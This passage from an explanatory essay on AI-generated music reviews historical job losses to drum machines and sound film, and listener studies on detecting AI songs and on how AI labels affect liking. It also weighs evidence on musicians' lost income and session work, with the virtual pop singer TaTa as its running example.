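Drum machines are a better precedent than Auto-Tune because they did put people out of work. In 1982 a London branch of the British Musicians' Union voted to ban them, along with synthesizers. The ban failed, and a few years later both were on much of the music in the charts. Sound film hurt musicians even more. Within a few years of its arrival in the late 1920s, American cinemas had dismissed thousands of musicians who had accompanied silent films, and audiences kept coming. The film studios hired only a small number of those musicians.

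Timbaland could be right that the public will get used to AI and still be wrong that it "doesn't replace anything". His argument about the lost spark depends on not having to call people, who would have charged for coming.

If Suno generated the vocal on "Glitch x Pulse", no singer earned a fee for it, and the makers haven't mentioned any session players. The project did give work to lyricists, a director and dancers, and later to a singer. Musicians may have lost work on TaTa's first single even if the total number of people hired was normal for a pop release.

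### Can listeners tell?

The Ipsos survey for Deezer, in which 97 percent of people failed a blind test, tested many people on only three clips of music. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Other clips might have given a very different result, and a 1970 recording may sound strange to young listeners for reasons unrelated to AI.

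Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful test in *Echoes of Humanity*. They paired songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit with human-made songs from before Suno existed, and kept the answers of 308 listeners, who had each judged four pairs. When the songs in a pair were picked at random, listeners who chose one as the AI song were right 53 percent of the time, about the same as chance. When the songs were similar, they were right 66 percent of the time, and 75 percent if the songs had lyrics.

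These percentages leave out the 43 percent of answers in which people said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't decide. All of those were wrong, so only about a third of all answers were right (0.57 × 0.60 ≈ 0.34).

Listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, which suggests that practice may train the ear. Formal study may help less. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, people with at least three years of conservatory-level training did no better than chance on AI-generated excerpts and misidentified most of the human pieces.

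Someone who hears TaTa in a playlist has no similar human song to compare her with, so most people would probably not notice that the vocal is generated. The Suno songs in *Echoes of Humanity* date from February 2025 or earlier, and newer models have likely made AI songs harder to recognize.

### Does an AI label make people like a song less?

In the Deezer survey, 40 percent of streaming users said they would skip fully AI-generated music without listening. *Dream machine* (2026) cites the survey as evidence that people lost interest in a track once they learned that AI had made it. But respondents only said what they would do, and Wendel, who announced the results for Deezer, describes no test of how they reacted to a track after learning this.

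Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, tested the effect of labels by describing the same music differently to different groups of listeners. The study had 178 participants and used 76 instrumental pieces, all made with AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, average liking was 2.88 in the group told that AI had composed the pieces, 3.18 in the group told they were film soundtracks, and 2.87 in the group told they were a mixture of human and AI work.

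The gap may have as much to do with films as with AI, because calling something a soundtrack makes it sound professional and invites people to imagine scenes. Adjusting for personality and attitudes to AI shrank the difference to 0.21, which was no longer statistically significant. The margin of error ran from −0.02 to 0.43, so there could be no effect, or one larger than the original gap. The choice of software mattered more, with people rating Suno's pieces 0.59 points higher than those from a competitor, Stable Audio.

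Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, asked 300 Americans whether they had imagined a story while listening to piano music. Listeners imagined one for 57 percent of the pieces labeled as human and 50 percent of those labeled as AI, regardless of whether a human or AI had composed them. The effect is modest, but it could matter for a virtual singer whose makers want her to star in films.

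Most of this research used music without singing. In *Moral echoes* (Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, 2026), 400 people in Britain and the United States listened to songs with Norwegian lyrics. Half read that a human musician had made and performed the songs, and half read that an AI model had. The study found no difference in liking or emotion between the two groups, though its sample was too small to rule out a slight one. A description of the performer doing something immoral did lower the ratings, for both human and AI performers.

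That suggests people who read that TaTa's producer put somebody else's beat into Suno might enjoy her songs less, even if they don't mind AI. But the experiment described the performer's behavior, and people may not hold a producer's conduct against a singer.

Genre seems to matter too. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviewed 18 listener studies and found mixed results. In one series of experiments, an AI label lowered liking for classical music but not consistently for electronic music. Another study, with 64 people and eight AI-generated pop songs, found no general penalty, and listeners reported more positive emotion for songs labeled as AI.

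TaTa makes electronic pop, so the AI label should hurt her less than it would hurt a pianist, and it probably can't explain her tiny audience by itself. But listeners on Spotify can skip her, unlike people in an experiment, who have to listen. The studies also measured reactions to short excerpts or single songs, while a pop star needs people to come back for years. According to He and Sun, there is little evidence so far about whether listeners form that kind of attachment to AI music.

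### What has happened to musicians' income?

There is much less evidence about income. The best-known number is a December 2024 forecast by CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators. Wendel summarizes it as nearly 25 percent of creators' revenue at risk by 2028, or as much as €4 billion. Not all of that would necessarily be lost. The societies' collections were still growing in 2024, so the forecast was based on assumptions about how quickly AI music would spread, not on a decline that had already begun.

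The study assumed that AI music would take about a fifth of streaming revenue by 2028. On Deezer it accounted for about 0.5 percent of streams in November 2025 and between 1 and 3 percent in 2026. To get from 2 percent to 20 percent in two years, its share would have to more than triple each year. This is possible, since its share has grown about that fast recently, but most of those plays were fake and earned no royalties. AI music's share could be higher on services that, unlike Deezer, recommend it.

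Royalties are a poor guide to session work because a backing singer or guitarist usually gets a fee for the day. When a producer generates the part instead, the musician loses that fee, but the songwriter's royalties stay the same. Many musicians have little income to spare. Martin Clancy, a music professor, told Fortune (2024) that most musicians and producers need two or three other jobs to make a living.

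AI also creates some paid work, at least in principle. The Fader reports that an anonymous producer is suing the rapper Ye for $220,000. The producer says he built more than 13 AI voice models and made over 400 vocal generations for two albums without being paid. If the claim is true, the new job took a lot of skilled labor and went unpaid, as work in music sometimes did before AI.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the recording sessions musicians have lost to AI generators. In the United States, the musicians' and performers' unions could probably produce one, because employers pay into benefit funds for union sessions. If those payments fell for backing vocals, strings or guitar while the number of new releases kept rising, that would be good evidence that generators had begun to replace session singers and players.
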